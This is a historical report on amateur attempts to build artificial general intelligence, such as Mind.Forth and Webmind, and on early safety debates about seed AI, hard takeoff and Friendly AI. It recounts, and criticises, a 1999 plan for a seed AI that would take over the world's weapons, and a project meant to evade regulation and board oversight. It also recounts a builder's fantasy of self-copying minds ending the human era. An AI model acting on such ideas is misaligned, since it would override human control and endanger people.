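# Amateur attempts to build artificial general intelligence and the early safety responses to them

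## Who the amateur builders were and where they argued

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is software that can learn and reason across most of the subjects a human can, rather than in one narrow task such as playing chess. Large laboratories now dominate the work, but from the 1980s on, individuals and small groups outside those laboratories also wrote programs that they hoped would become general minds. In this report, a builder is anyone who is writing, or has announced a plan to write, a program meant to become an AGI. From about 2000, a few people on futurist mailing lists, some of whom had been builders themselves, began to argue that such a project might succeed and kill everyone as a result.

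The label "artificial general intelligence" came later than many of the programs. According to IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel popularized the phrase in 2007 as the title of a book, at the suggestion of Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind. In 2001 Goertzel was still using the term "real AI" for programs with general intelligence, self-awareness and autonomy, which he conceded remained more or less science fiction.

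### What counts as an amateur project

An amateur project is an attempt by one person or a small group to build AGI without the backing of a university, a government or a large company. The word refers to resources and implies nothing about talent or training, and some amateurs had been professors.

Arthur T. Murray of Seattle is the clearest case of an amateur builder. He worked alone, using a home computer, on a program called Mind.Forth.

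Open-source groups are harder to classify because it can be hard to tell what they are trying to build. In *PDKB-MELD*, David W. (2000) opened a mailing list for one such group, which was assembling a knowledge base. His program only checked the syntax of statements in MELD, the project's language, though he wanted it to become smarter. The group had an amateur's resources, but whether it was trying to build a mind depends on whether its members expected the knowledge base to become one or only to be useful to one. The syntax checker is not evidence for either. Subscribers to the SL4 mailing list came closer in the spring of 2001, when they were discussing an open-source program that would improve itself, as Arctic Fox (2001) reported in *Re: Making HAL Your Pal*. Such a discussion counts as a project only once someone announces a plan to write the code.

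Webmind Inc., a New York start-up, barely fits the definition of an amateur effort because it was a large company. Goertzel and five co-founders set out to create and sell a thinking machine. In *Waking Up from the Economy of Dreams*, Goertzel (2001) wrote that the company had 130 staff at one point, 60 of them in Brazil. He wrote elsewhere that the AI team peaked at 50 scientists and engineers on four continents. He gave both figures around the time the company closed in April 2001.

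Webmind seems to have begun as an amateur project and outgrown that description by the time it had 130 employees. Its early money came from private people and small investors. The family of one co-founder, Lisa Pazer, provided seed funding that was enough for a few months. A Wall Street Journal column then brought in wealthy readers, a friend made a substantial loan, and a small Chicago venture firm followed. The recruits were also recognizably from the amateur world. Goertzel described recruits who had taught themselves a discipline and worked for years on their own projects in their spare time. Anton Kolonin had been writing a program in Novosibirsk that he, too, called Webmind, and the logician Pei Wang arrived with a half-finished thinking machine.

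### From Good's argument to seed AI

The argument that made such projects look momentous predates nearly all of them. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the British statistician I. J. Good (1965) began by claiming that human survival depends on the early construction of an "ultraintelligent machine", which he defined as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, Good reasoned, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than people can, and an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow, leaving human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention people ever need make, he wrote, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. The novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge quoted the core of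 this passage in his 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity*, where many later readers encountered it.

Good (1959) had already written, in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, that the explosion might lead to a utopia or to the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing would be to give the machines the aim of serving human beings. He also forecast that such a machine would more probably than not exist within the twentieth century (quoted on organism.earth's page of quotations from Good).

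Good's argument does not justify the word "unquestionably", though. He argued that each machine could design a better one, but he did not say how much better. Suppose the first redesign adds 10 points of ability and every later one adds half as much as the one before. The gains then approach a total of 20 points. If instead every redesign adds 10 per cent to the last machine's ability, ability grows without limit. Good gave no reason to expect the second pattern. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the writer who became the best known of the safety advocates, opened a much later paper with the same paragraph from Good, and treated the growth rate of a mind that uses its abilities to improve itself as an open problem. Muehlhauser (2012), writing with Anna Salamon, addressed a different doubt, arguing that people underestimate the likelihood of outcomes that can come about in many separate ways, including an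 intelligence explosion.

Good's argument also starts at a high level, with a machine that already outthinks everyone. He expected it to contain vast artificial neural circuitry, which was unlikely equipment for an amateur working at home. Yudkowsky's idea of a seed AI lowered the starting point. LessWrong, the discussion site he later founded, defines a seed AI as an AGI that repeatedly rewrites its own source code without human help, beginning with minimal intelligence and ending at or above the human level. The programmer would have to write only the seed, which understandably appealed to people with no budget and later worried people who had been content to ignore them. According to the same source, no seed AI is known to exist.

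A hard takeoff, which forum writers also call "FOOM", is a rise from modest to far superhuman ability too fast for people to react. One can accept Good's argument but reject a hard takeoff, for instance by supposing that each round of redesign takes years of testing and new hardware. The economist Robin Hanson disputed the point with Yudkowsky in late 2008, in an exchange later published as Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. Much of the case for worrying about small projects depends on this point, because a slow rise would give other people time to notice a program getting out of hand and stop it, while a fast enough one would leave no chance to try again after the first careless builder succeeded.

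Friendly AI is Yudkowsky's term for an AI whose design keeps its goals reliably good for people as it improves itself. The Singularity Institute, the non-profit that grew up around his work, feared that a powerful AI could harm people through indifference rather than resentment. People need scarce resources to survive, and the AI might have other uses for those resources.

### The places of discussion

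Builders and critics communicated mostly in writing. Their oldest forum was Usenet, a network of discussion groups that Tom Truscott and Jim Ellis, graduate students at Duke University, devised in 1979. Home programmers could post freely in its unmoderated AI groups, such as comp.ai.philosophy, where the announcement of a new mind could appear next to a student's question about logic.

The Extropians list drew a narrower crowd. Max More and Tom Morrow founded its parent body, the Extropy Institute, in 1990, according to *The Subculture*. The institute promoted the use of technology to overcome the limits of human biology. More recalled in the Roots of Progress newsletter that its founders were two graduate students with no money. In *Re: Diminishing degrees of separation*, More (2001) confirmed that Perry Metzger started the email list and pointed to 1991 as the date. The Observer (1995)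 described the Extropians as a loose association of programmers, philosophy graduates, scientists and libertarians. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* names Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of academic AI, among the notable subscribers, along with Hanson, Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

That list covered cryonics, nanotechnology and many other topics besides AI. In April 1999, Yudkowsky (1999) announced a separate list, with restricted membership, in *LIST: Singularitarians*. He asked strangers to send him either their intended first post or a reason he should be begging them to join. The members' common purpose, he wrote, was to bring about the Singularity "as fast as possible". He took the term from Vinge, who saw the creation of greater-than-human intelligence as its essence.

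The SL4 mailing list came next. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of the rationality community* dates its first email to 6 February 2000. LessWrong's *History of Less Wrong* dates its creation by Yudkowsky to around 2001, which must be too late, since Greg A (2000), in *Re: washington post article*, was replying to a March 2000 message on the list. The name stands for "Shock Level Four". Yudkowsky explained in *Re: META: How many Transhumanist Moms and Dads?* that a shock level measures which future technologies a person can accept calmly. Someone at level two is comfortable with galactic exploration, and level four was for the most extreme prospects. In the memoir *My recollection of how this all got started*, a participant recalls that AGI was the big subject and that whether it would be safe by default was one of the important questions.

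Conditions on SL4 differed from those on Usenet. Yudkowsky (2002), in *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, called SL4 a "topic focus" list rather than a "free speech" list, and said advanced topics were preferred to going over the basics again. That did not guarantee expertise. In the comments under *Book Review*, a 2019 blog post by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, one reader looked back on SL4 "in horror" and claimed that its participants had known nothing. The same commenter also praised his own genius, which may make him a less reliable judge. The lists still provide a record of what people feared and planned, but a subscriber's confidence about how an AGI would behave is weak evidence about AGI.

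The Singularity Institute grew out of the same circle. In *History of ExI and Foresight?* (September 1999), Yudkowsky asked the Extropians how their institute and a similar one, the Foresight Institute, had found their first funders and volunteers and become non-profits. He added that readers could guess why he was asking. According to Timelines Wiki, the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence was founded in July 2000. It was later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It began small and relied on donations from its readers. In *The SIAI Voice* (2004), a newsletter sent to SL4, the institute thanked the donors of the previous two months for supporting "Friendly AI research" and stressed that it valued gifts as small as $10.

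Goertzel ran a separate AGI list from the early 2000s, where builders could discuss designs. Hanson then started the blog Overcoming Bias in November 2006, with Yudkowsky among its writers, and Yudkowsky used his posts from it to launch LessWrong in February 2009. He moved to blogs because he was dissatisfied with the discussion on SL4, where, according to LessWrong, he had often complained about how badly the people he argued with could think. The new site's declared subject was human rationality. The audience changed less than the format. In *everything-list and the Singularity*, the programmer Wei Dai told subscribers to his own philosophy list that many people from the Singularity Institute had been following it for years. A builder who announced a project in one of these places could expect readers of the others to hear of it.

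### Why a home project looked possible

Like Good, Ben Goertzel at first imagined a machine on a grand scale. *Webmind's Digital Environment*, an unpublished manuscript by Ben and Ted Goertzel, recounts that he began by assuming a mind would need special equipment, possibly a biological computer that grew its own memory. When that proved to be decades away, he considered massively parallel supercomputers, which existed but were scarce and hard to access. His first prototype, in 1994, did little except make the computer run out of memory. He then reasoned that each ordinary computer on the Internet could act as a neuron in a much larger brain. He had no results to support this hope yet, but it meant that an outsider could start with cheap machines instead of a supercomputer.

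Software and collaborators had also become easier to find. Free compilers and the free operating system Linux gave hobbyists tools that people had once needed an institution to get, and builders could find collaborators without leaving home. Cassio Pennachin, a 21-year-old student in Brazil, answered an online job advertisement from Webmind by offering to work for a month without pay, and he ended up managing its Brazilian office. Some people on the lists thought builders had to share their work openly. In the exchange that Arctic Fox joined in 2001, the programmer Adrian Tymes told Yudkowsky that, in practice, nobody could build the system without first publishing notes detailed enough for a stranger to build it.

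The lack of an agreed theory probably mattered most. Academic and commercial AI had produced programs for chess and medical diagnosis, each good only in its own domain, but no consensus on how to design a general mind. Without an agreed design to carry out, an amateur's good idea might count for more than a professor's budget. The Singularity Institute similarly wrote that AI was probably a software problem awaiting new insight, and that faster hardware alone would not solve it. The lack of a theory also meant that nobody could prove a given home-made design would fail, and its inventor had no better means of showing that it would work. Good had said that designing his machine would require a better understanding of the brain, of thought, or of both.

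People who shared these lists and most of these premises came to very different conclusions. Murray believed that one programmer working at home could write a mind. The young Yudkowsky wanted somebody to build a self-improving program as quickly as possible, but he later came to believe that a theory of safe goals had to exist before anyone wrote the code. Goertzel thought that people would learn how to make an AGI safe by building early versions and studying how those versions behaved. Others doubted that amateur projects were capable enough to endanger anybody.

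## The view that one programmer can write a mind

Arthur T. Murray believed that AI projects failed because their programmers had no theory of what a mind is, and that someone who had such a theory could write the program alone. He posted as Mentifex, a word he made up from Latin to mean "mindmaker". The *AI Mind FAQ*, which accompanied his program, argues that a project aiming at less than a whole mind can at best produce an isolated tool, and that one aiming at a whole mind will fail if its programmers do not know what to implement. It adds that letting a mind evolve from the bottom up might work, but only for someone with "millions of years to wait for results", so the remaining option is to work out a theory and then code it.

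In *User Manual of MindForth Artificial Intelligence for Robots*, Mentifex compared this approach to that of the Wright brothers, who worked out a theory of flight before they built an aeroplane. He wrote that the theory of mind had been far harder to develop than the software, although each took him more than a dozen years. As proof that the program could think, he invited people to run it and watch.

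Because the field had no agreed theory, a lone programmer had a chance, but only if his own theory was right. The Wright brothers, by comparison, had tested their theory of flight with gliders and a wind tunnel before they fitted an engine.

### Murray's theory of mind

Murray (1981), in *Know Thyself*, described the mind as a set of parallel memory channels, one for each sense. He pictured each channel as a flat ribbon of thousands of fibres, with each fibre made up of a long line of storage points, or nodes. At every moment, what a person sees fills the next row of nodes across the visual ribbon, and what the person hears fills the next row across the auditory one. Murray called each filled row a slice, and its contents never change afterwards. The ribbons are blank at birth and have room for more than a hundred years of slices. He suggested that a robot could loop back and erase its oldest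 slices instead of running out of room.

Another kind of fibre, the associative tag, crosses the ribbons at a right angle and joins the slices that the senses recorded at the same moment. If a child sees a dog while somebody says "dog", the tag for that moment joins the image to the sound, so that either can later bring back the other. A tag never joins two different moments, so to connect today's dog with last year's, the mind presumably has to compare today's image with those stored along the visual ribbon, since Murray designed the channels to compare as well as store.

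Motor channels run beside the sensory ones but do not record events. Activating a node in a motor channel sends a signal to contract a muscle. Murray put an abstract core above this grid, which he thought would bring a nervous system to the level of a smart mammal such as a dog. He added a language structure on top of the core, and he thought this structure made a mind rational.

Around January 1985, Murray posted a nine-sentence version of the theory to a Usenet AI group. Murray (1985) wrote in *Artificial Intelligence* that mind emerges where associative tags converge to form hierarchies of concepts. In his later programs, a concept is a long fibre with a node for each time the concept came up. The language module finds the most active concepts and arranges their words into a sentence.

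A diagram in *AI Wars* (1999), one of Murray's later posts, shows how he meant the parts to fit together. The word "dog" in the hearing channel and an image in the vision channel both connect to an idea. The idea leads to fear, which triggers shaking, and to a decision, which can trigger running or petting.

The replies in 1985 were mostly dismissive, but two addressed the substance. Don Steiny pointed out that the linguist Noam Chomsky had argued against this view of language more than 20 years earlier. Murray later called his own theory Chomskyan because it used rules of grammar to control the associations. Paul Benjamin wrote that the hard test of any idea in AI is a working program that implements it, and that he would find such a program extremely interesting.

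### From Mind.REXX to JavaScript

Murray began writing that program eight years later, on 27 July 1993. He had planned to use the language Smalltalk, but the free teaching version was too limited, so he used ARexx, the version of the REXX scripting language on his Commodore Amiga home computer. That August he mailed copies to fifty people who had attended a REXX symposium. In *Mind.rexx*, Murray (1993) still made modest claims, calling his theory "very untested and unproven" and appealing to better programmers to make the program smarter and more conscious.

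By December 1994, Mind.REXX started with 64 primitive concepts, according to the announcement *Mind.rexx AI public domain* (1994). Murray recalled in *Rexx is 20 today* that the program's release drew only three major responses. Two came from Forth programmers and the third from a mainframe programmer who tried for several months to move the program to an IBM machine. By then Murray had decided that Mind.REXX was "terribly flawed". REXX made it so easy to join pieces of text that he had lumped characters together where he should have handled them one at a time.

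Forth, a minimal language popular with robot builders, did not allow that shortcut. An engineer who built robots as a hobby visited Murray in Seattle to teach him some Forth, but the rewriting "bogged down" in June 1995, according to *Mindlink Brain to Robot*. Murray returned to it in earnest in 1998. In 2001 he translated Mind.Forth into JavaScript so that people could run it by clicking a link.

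That year he also changed how the program built sentences. Until then it had activated a subject, a verb and an object together and strung them into a sentence. Under the new method, each concept it selected helped determine the next.

### One sentence through the program

When a user types "cats eat fish", Mind.Forth stores the letters in its hearing memory and compares each word with the words already there. A familiar word keeps its existing concept number, and a new word gets a new one. The parser then assigns the word a part of speech, and the program writes a node for it into its concept memory. The node holds the concept's number, activity level and part of speech, along with links to its neighbours in the sentence and to the English vocabulary. The node for EAT points back to CATS and forward to FISH. If the user also types "horses eat hay", the program creates another EAT node, which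 points to HORSES and HAY.

The user now asks "what do cats eat". The word "cats" raises the activity of the recent CATS nodes, and some of that activity passes to the EAT node linked to them. The word "eat" then raises the activity of both EAT nodes, but the one linked to CATS was already more active. It passes more activity to its object, so FISH becomes more active than HAY. Murray called this the "slosh-over" effect.

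Getting the effect to work took years of tuning. In March 2007 Murray got better results from the JavaScript version by adding a line of code that doubled a verb node's activity and then increased it by 16. This might help by widening the gap between nodes. If the EAT node linked to CATS had an activity of 20 and the other EAT node had 10, the new line would raise them to 56 and 36, increasing the gap from 10 to 20. He still had to find the right size for the boost, because with the wrong one the subject of a sentence could reappear as its object.

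To print an answer, the program makes the most active noun the subject and then picks a verb and an object. It lowers the activity of each concept after using it, to avoid repeating the word immediately. The user sees CATS EAT FISH. The *Artificial Mind Control Panel*, the page where people ran the JavaScript version, lists five verbs that could follow CATS, including CHASE and LOVE, and three possible objects for EAT.

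Murray was right that this differs from retrieving a canned reply, which is how A.L.I.C.E., a conversation program by Richard Wallace, worked. In *Dr. Richard Wallace, part 3*, Wallace told readers of the technology site Slashdot that the program had enough canned replies to give an interview about consciousness. One reply described A.L.I.C.E. as "the latest result in artificial intelligence". A program's statements about its own intelligence are therefore poor evidence that it is intelligent, and Murray was right to ask people to look at the mechanism.

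Mind.Forth's answer about cats is the sentence the user typed a moment earlier, and a simple table of subjects, verbs and objects would return it just as well. In his FAQ, Murray argues that a network is better than a database because it links concepts more easily and resembles a brain more closely. Neither reason is evidence that Mind.Forth could infer anything it had not been told.

The program also needed a cooperative user. Writing as Mentifex, Murray advised people to leave out punctuation, use plural nouns and introduce only one new word per sentence. A misspelled word could stay in memory and garble later output until somebody typed it correctly. When nobody typed, the program ran through its few dozen built-in concepts and began to repeat itself. A 2002 version searched only about six positions away in memory for a linked concept, on the assumption that words would be short.

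### The published accounts and the promised dates

Paul Frenger, a physician who designed robots and wrote about Forth, discussed Murray's work in December 1998 and December 2004 in *ACM SIGPLAN Notices*, a journal of the Association for Computing Machinery's programming-languages group. In the later article, *Forth and AI revisited*, he recalled that Mind.Forth could understand English sentences in subject-verb-object form, learn new things, and associate recent experiences with older memories. He called the code complex and opaque but thought a dedicated student would find much of value in it.

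The cats example requires roughly these abilities. "Understand" may mean only dividing a short sentence into its parts and storing the links between them. Frenger's articles show that someone other than Murray found the program worth studying, but they do not support Murray's much larger claim that he had solved the core problem of AI.

On 20 May 1998, Murray (1998) promised in *What AI Language?* that he would either create "a genuine Robot AI" with Mind.Forth that year or go on to other things in life, but he did neither. According to his own manual, Mind.Forth became a genuine AI on 7 June 2006, eight years after the promise, and did not become "AI-Complete" until 22 January 2008. He reached the 2006 breakthrough, the slosh-over effect, while "tweaking some parameters".

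The manual also includes a timeline, since missed, that put human-level AI in 2010 and both superintelligence and the Singularity in 2012. Murray (2016) described a new Forth version as "closer to being done than to simply being started". *Extrapolating First Working AGI MindForth* (2018) announced that AGI had arrived in the program. Murray was still revising his theory of consciousness in June 2021, when he posted *Updated Mentifex Theory of COnsciousness for Artificial Intelligence* (Murray, 2021).

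A missed deadline does not refute a theory, since programmers miss deadlines for many reasons. But it is hard to tell what Murray would have counted as failure. Murray wrote in *Introduction to Artificial Intelligence Programming* that the test of good AI programming is "viability out on the wild Web". A program that could not think could pass that test if people copied it widely because it was free and amusing.

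### What the newsgroups objected to

Murray had introduced his 1998 promise by saying that Mind.Forth differed from all previous attempts at AI because it was based on a well-developed unified theory of cognition. The next day, Randolph Jones asked whether Murray meant that ACT-R and Soar, two academic programs that model human thinking, were not unified theories, or only that they were not well developed. The question mattered because Murray's case for working alone depended on the professionals having no theory.

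The fullest criticism came in September 2003, after Murray advertised a set of proposed standards to several newsgroups in *Standards in Artificial Intelligence*. David B. Held answered that a good theory explains what people have already observed and predicts something they have not, and that Murray's did neither. He said he would change his mind if Murray predicted some new fact about intelligence that experiments or observations of neurological patients later confirmed, or produced a program at least as intelligent as current projects.

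Held thought ACT-R showed the right way to work. Its researchers published papers that each proposed a detailed model of how the brain solves one particular problem. He complained that Murray's diagrams skipped over circuits that scientists had spent their careers studying.

In a follow-up in *Standards in Artificial Intelligence*, Held (2003) also predicted that Mind.Forth would end up like SHRDLU, an early program that could converse about a world of toy blocks but was terrible at everything else. Murray answered many of the objections one at a time.

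| Held's objection | Murray's reply |
|---|---|
| The design is brittle. | It is, but somebody has to build a brittle mind before cleverer people can make it tolerate faults. |
| It depends on one language. | Several grammars and vocabularies can share one set of concepts. |
| It will not scale up. | It will scale once enough freelance programmers have joined. |
| Giving each word a number is silly. | The numbers stand in for bundles of nerve fibres, as a place to start. |
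| A serious project would use many processors. | The unity of a mind may rule that out. |

Most of these replies leave the difficulty for someone else to solve later. Murray also admitted that he had no answer when Held asked whether an AI would have the same feeling on seeing red as a person does. That hardly counts against him, since nobody else had a settled answer. More damaging was his statement that reasoning by syllogism was "the next step", which he would take if he obtained funding. A program that cannot yet infer a third statement from two others is a long way from a general mind. In reply to Held's main demand, he offered neither a prediction nor a comparison with any current project.

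Held overstated one point when he accused Murray of treating everything in the brain beyond the senses as a blank slate. Murray did assume that memory starts blank, but he also built in a grammar and a starting vocabulary. He could have replied that the mind in his theory was only partly blank, but he did not.

### Other people's projects

Murray was one of many people sharing AI code. In October 2001 he counted 354 open-source AI projects on SourceForge, a website that hosts free software (Murray, 2001). He thought many of them showed enormous energy and talent but no particular theoretical grounding. Elsewhere he conceded that many were technically more advanced than his own and far better programmed. The count gives an idea of how much hobby and volunteer work was going on, but it is at most an upper limit on attempts to build a mind, because an AI project could have a less ambitious aim.

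He worked hard to recruit some of these people. Murray (2001) reported in *A.I. in the news* that he handed out several hundred flyers at a large AI conference in Seattle in August 2001. Programmers started versions of Mind.Forth in other languages, and Frank J. Russo built one that could send email and surf the web. But Russo left the thinking to Murray's original, so his additions did not strengthen the central idea.

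The notes for *Virtual Mind* (1999), a smaller home project, describe a similar mechanism with a much more modest purpose. The program stored associations between its surroundings and its internal states, and chose what to do according to which associations were active. The programmer wanted a virtual animal that could wander through MUDs, text-based worlds shared online, and seem lifelike enough for people to treat it as a creature. But a program cannot consistently explore the objects in a MUD unless it can interpret language very well, so the programmer dropped the plan and began making a simple virtual world instead. Murray's mechanism had much the same trouble with ordinary language, and he treated this as a matter of adding vocabulary and grammar later.

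### Whether anyone called the programs dangerous

Murray himself cheerfully made the most dramatic claims about Mind.Forth. Writing as Mentifex, he compared the program to a genie that had left its bottle and "can never be contained again". He imagined artificial minds making thousands of copies of themselves across the web. He wrote that once these minds had learned to program computers, people would hand over the job to them and the human era would end.

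He did not claim that Mind.Forth could do any of this yet. He called it a seed AI only in the sense that other programs might grow out of it, and said that human programmers still had to write each new version. It was therefore not a seed AI in Yudkowsky's sense.

Murray's critics in these exchanges worried about wasted time. In 1985 Gary Cottrell wanted a moderator to spare readers from such posts, and Held objected to Murray's use of volunteer labour. Brian Whatcott, who passed along one of Murray's announcements to a physics mailing list, thought the program might make an amusing conversation piece for a science museum. The only hazard he mentioned, in *ai brain*, was that the download might contain a virus. Hugh Aguilar came closest to a warning in the thread *inching closer on the singularity clock 33300*. He wrote that computers would become sentient and consider humans subservient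 to them only in a war. People who thought Mind.Forth could not work had no reason to fear it, though we can infer little from its failure about what a better design might do.

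## The view that a self-improving program should be built quickly, and why its advocate gave it up

Unlike Murray, who had a running program but little theory, Eliezer Yudkowsky had an elaborate theory and a deadline but no program in the late 1990s. He later became the best-known critic of such projects. *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999) laid out the steps he thought would lead from the software of the day to a seed AI. He wrote that he did not intend the plan as speculation and meant to spend his life carrying it out. He was still revising the document in April 2001.

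### The case for hurrying

Yudkowsky wanted to create at least one greater-than-human mind with enough power to prevent catastrophe and take the next step into the future. In his scenario, the finished AI develops nanotechnology (the construction of devices atom by atom), probably within a couple of days. It then spreads tiny machines around the world to disable nuclear weapons and shut down riots. He also expected an end to the roughly 150,000 deaths that occurred every day. Each year of delay would mean about 55 million more deaths, so anyone who asked a builder to slow down needed a very good reason.

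He also based his deadline on nanotechnology, which he thought armies would turn into weapons that could kill everyone. He estimated that, without a special effort to speed up any of the technologies, nanotechnology had an even chance of arriving by 2010, AI would arrive in about 2020, and uploading, the transfer of human minds into computers, would arrive in about 2040. On that schedule the weapons would come before AI or uploading, and he expected them to destroy the world. AI seemed the easiest of the rival technologies to speed up, so he set a target of 2010 for the seed AI, and preferably 2005.

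These dates were guesses. Yudkowsky started from forecasts such as the 1995 prediction by Eric Drexler, the writer who popularized nanotechnology, that it would arrive in 2015. He then moved the date earlier because of recent laboratory work and investment. Nobody had built nanotechnological weapons by 2010. His odds may still have been reasonable in 1999, but the whole argument for haste depended on a gap of about ten years between two uncertain dates.

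He knew that some people would prefer a Singularity that began with uploaded humans, because they thought human minds would be nicer. He doubted that it mattered whether an adult mind had started out as a baby human or a baby AI. Even if it did, he argued, fighting between the two camps would slow both down and make nanotechnological war more likely. He said people could not "afford to be picky, at all" about which kind of Singularity they got.

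The argument depends mostly on this step. Suppose that hurrying raises the chance of AI arriving before the weapons from 40 to 60 per cent. If any AI will turn out well, hurrying is clearly right. But if an AI built carefully always turns out well and a rushed one does so only half the time, hurrying gives a 30 per cent chance of a good result and taking care gives 40 per cent. Yudkowsky's plan included a method for comparing actions by the probability and value of their outcomes, but his worked example had only two outcomes, "nanowar" and "Singularity", with no separate entry for an AI that killed everyone.

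He did not expect governments to help. He believed that attempts to suppress a technology only do more damage. He wanted the project to be ready to evade any regulation it could not prevent. The programmers might have to move to Australia or China, or work anonymously and submit their code in encrypted form.

### Who would write what

*The Plan to Singularity* originally proposed a very large project that would start small. Yudkowsky thought a mind was too complex for any single project with a realistic budget. Volunteers would therefore develop the core of the AI as open-source software, as they had developed Linux, and anyone could use it for free. It would first be used to help programmers find bugs and maintain their code, and a program that understood other programs would be partway to understanding itself. Businesses would adopt it because it made their own software cheaper to develop,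 and some would then build on it.

The work had two lines. Flare was a programming language, and Aicore was the AI. The main stages were as follows.

| Stage | Who would do the work | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Flare Zero | One full-time programmer, then volunteers | A simplified first version of the language |
| Aicore One | Yudkowsky, then a small paid team and volunteers | A framework that could reason about a subject once somebody had described it |
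| Self-optimizing compiler | The wider community of users and programmers | An AI able to read and rewrite any program, including its own |
| Aicore Three | The same community | Parts that learn to work together without human help |
| Elisson | Probably a central research team | The seed AI |

Yudkowsky thought he could explain Flare to another programmer in about a month and then leave it to them. He estimated that Aicore would take two to three years from that point to do something impressive, and about four to gain a substantial number of users. He called all these estimates wild guesses.

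He estimated that about $100,000 would get the work started and that $300,000 would fund it for three years. If there was no money, he knew of at least three people who might volunteer part-time. For the later stages, he thought $10 million might be enough if time were unlimited, but that finishing before the weapons were developed could cost between $100 million and $1 billion. He expected the amateur project to grow into an industry and hoped that Silicon Valley millionaires would pay for it.

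When Yudkowsky wrote his proposals for running the Singularity Institute, he feared that its board of directors would interfere with the AI's design. In his "nightmare scenario", the directors lose their nerve when the seed AI is almost ready and start "demanding unworkable Asimov Laws", a reference to the rules in Isaac Asimov's fiction that forbid robots to harm people. Yudkowsky wanted whoever understood the AI best to decide how to program it. He thought it was enough that such a person would be unlikely to do anything "blatantly suicidal" on purpose. He also wanted contracts that let the staff resign together and take the code with them.

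These arrangements would have protected the engineers from the board, but they included no safeguard against an honest mistake by the engineers. Yudkowsky acknowledged that the engineers might make mistakes, but he thought turning the design into a political question would be worse.

In a note added after the institute's creation in July 2000, he called much of the plan obsolete. He wrote that an AI industry might be unnecessary, and that the institute no longer planned to work through open source but would have a private research team build the seed AI in three stages. He thought a better understanding of seed AI might make it possible to build one with fewer resources, but he kept the older plan in reserve in case the problem proved harder than he expected.

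Late in this period, he suggested that a few people might be enough, reversing what he had argued about a year earlier. He attributed the change to progress in his own theory but did not cite a program that had tested it.

### *Coding a Transhuman AI*

The theory had begun in an argument with Max More, the co-founder of the Extropy Institute. More was sure that human-level AI would come but doubted that it would lead immediately to drastically superhuman intelligence. In *Human AI to superhuman*, a message to the Extropians list in September 1998, Yudkowsky called this the best objection anyone had raised and wrote that *Coding a Transhuman AI* had grown out of his attempt to answer it.

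Yudkowsky (1998) announced a half-finished version, already 210 kilobytes of text, in *SITE: Coding A Transhuman AI*. His alternative titles included "How to Build a Power in 3 Easy Steps and 35 Hard Steps", where a "Power" is a mind far beyond the human level.

Yudkowsky's AI would consist of many "domdules", or domain modules, each for one subject. He rejected the idea that intelligence would come from a few simple principles and a lot of hardware. Each domdule would have four jobs, which he called representing, noticing, understanding and inventing. A domdule for computer code, for example, would represent a program as a structure of connected parts. It would notice simple facts, such as that two parts always produce the same result. It would understand what those facts mean for the program's purpose, in this case that one of the parts is unnecessary. It would then invent a version without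 that part.

Yudkowsky called the domdule for code a "codic cortex", by analogy with the visual cortex, which processes sight. People have no codic cortex, so he compared a human programmer to a blind person painting one dot at a time. In *What is a codic cortex?*, Yudkowsky (2000) stressed that he meant the analogy exactly. The codic cortex would make the features of code visible to the rest of the mind, as the visual cortex does for edges and shapes, but it would not turn goals into designs.

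Once the AI could see code in this way, it could examine and rewrite its own. In a November 1999 message, Yudkowsky wrote that it would keep doing so until it reached the limits of its hardware or was clever enough to invent nanotechnology.

Yudkowsky's answer to More depended on how fast self-improvement would go near the human level. In *The Plan to Singularity*, he argued that modern humans are better computer programmers than Neanderthals were, so an AI reaching human intelligence should become sharply better at programming. It would then improve itself faster and pass straight through the human level. The comparison is weak because Neanderthals never had computers, so we can't know how well they would have programmed. Even if the difference is real, it does not tell us how much a program gains from each rewrite, which Good had also left out. Yudkowsky thought the AI was unlikely to stop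 at about the human level, and wrote that if it did, the institute would have to announce it and "hope for the best".

The 1998 table of contents already included sections called "Interim Goal Systems" and "The Prime Directive: No Asimov Laws". In *Re: benevolent or disinterested AIs*, Yudkowsky (1999) referred a reader to those sections for why such laws were "a really, really bad idea". So he had thought about goals from early on, but he most wanted to avoid people imposing rules on the AI.

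His confidence grew with the second version. In *SITE: Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a*, Yudkowsky (2000) told the Extropians in May 2000 that "the theory of general intelligence has arrived". He was more restrained in *Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a published*, on the website of the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology group, where he wrote that he expected to extend the paper considerably and might revise it.

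### Flare

In June 1999 a reader of the first version asked Yudkowsky whether he had started to build the AI. Yudkowsky (1999), in *Re: Eliezer's Seed AI concept*, replied that he first needed massive hardware, volunteers able to write a new kind of software, and a community of programmers willing to do it. He worried that ordinary software no longer needed faster chips, and that if customers stopped buying them, manufacturers would not earn enough to develop the machines his AI would run on. He wanted word processors and accounting programs that got better, not just faster, with more computing power. Nobody had a good language for writing such programs, so he was designing one.

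The language, Flare, would store programs, their data and their current state in XML, a text format that labels every item and lets people add new labels freely. Yudkowsky called Flare "annotative" because a programmer, or another program, could attach a note to any part of the code. For example, a programmer could note that a price should never fall below zero, and a debugging program could then look for places where it did. He argued that because people think by noting facts about things, a language that worked the same way would be closer to human thought.

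Flare was also a route to the AI. An AI could learn to read programs that carried notes about what their parts were for. It could then translate code from other languages into Flare, and Flare into fast machine code. Eventually it could do the same with its own source code. He said he realized in the early hours of 28 April 1999 that this path might lead all the way to the Singularity.

He had more than half a megabyte of design notes for Flare but no final design and nothing he could publish. He called the current stage "Flare Negative One" and admitted to "aggravated vaporware", meaning that he had advertised software that did not exist. He still wanted to start with Flare because it was easier to explain than Aicore and would give the institute an early success. He said he felt guilty about spending time on anything except AI.

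### *Creating Friendly AI*

By the middle of 2001, Yudkowsky was treating the AI's goals as a separate subject. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), he devoted nearly 300 pages to designing an AI that would benefit people and not harm them. He wrote that failure could do as much harm as success could do good, and that the future of humanity was at stake.

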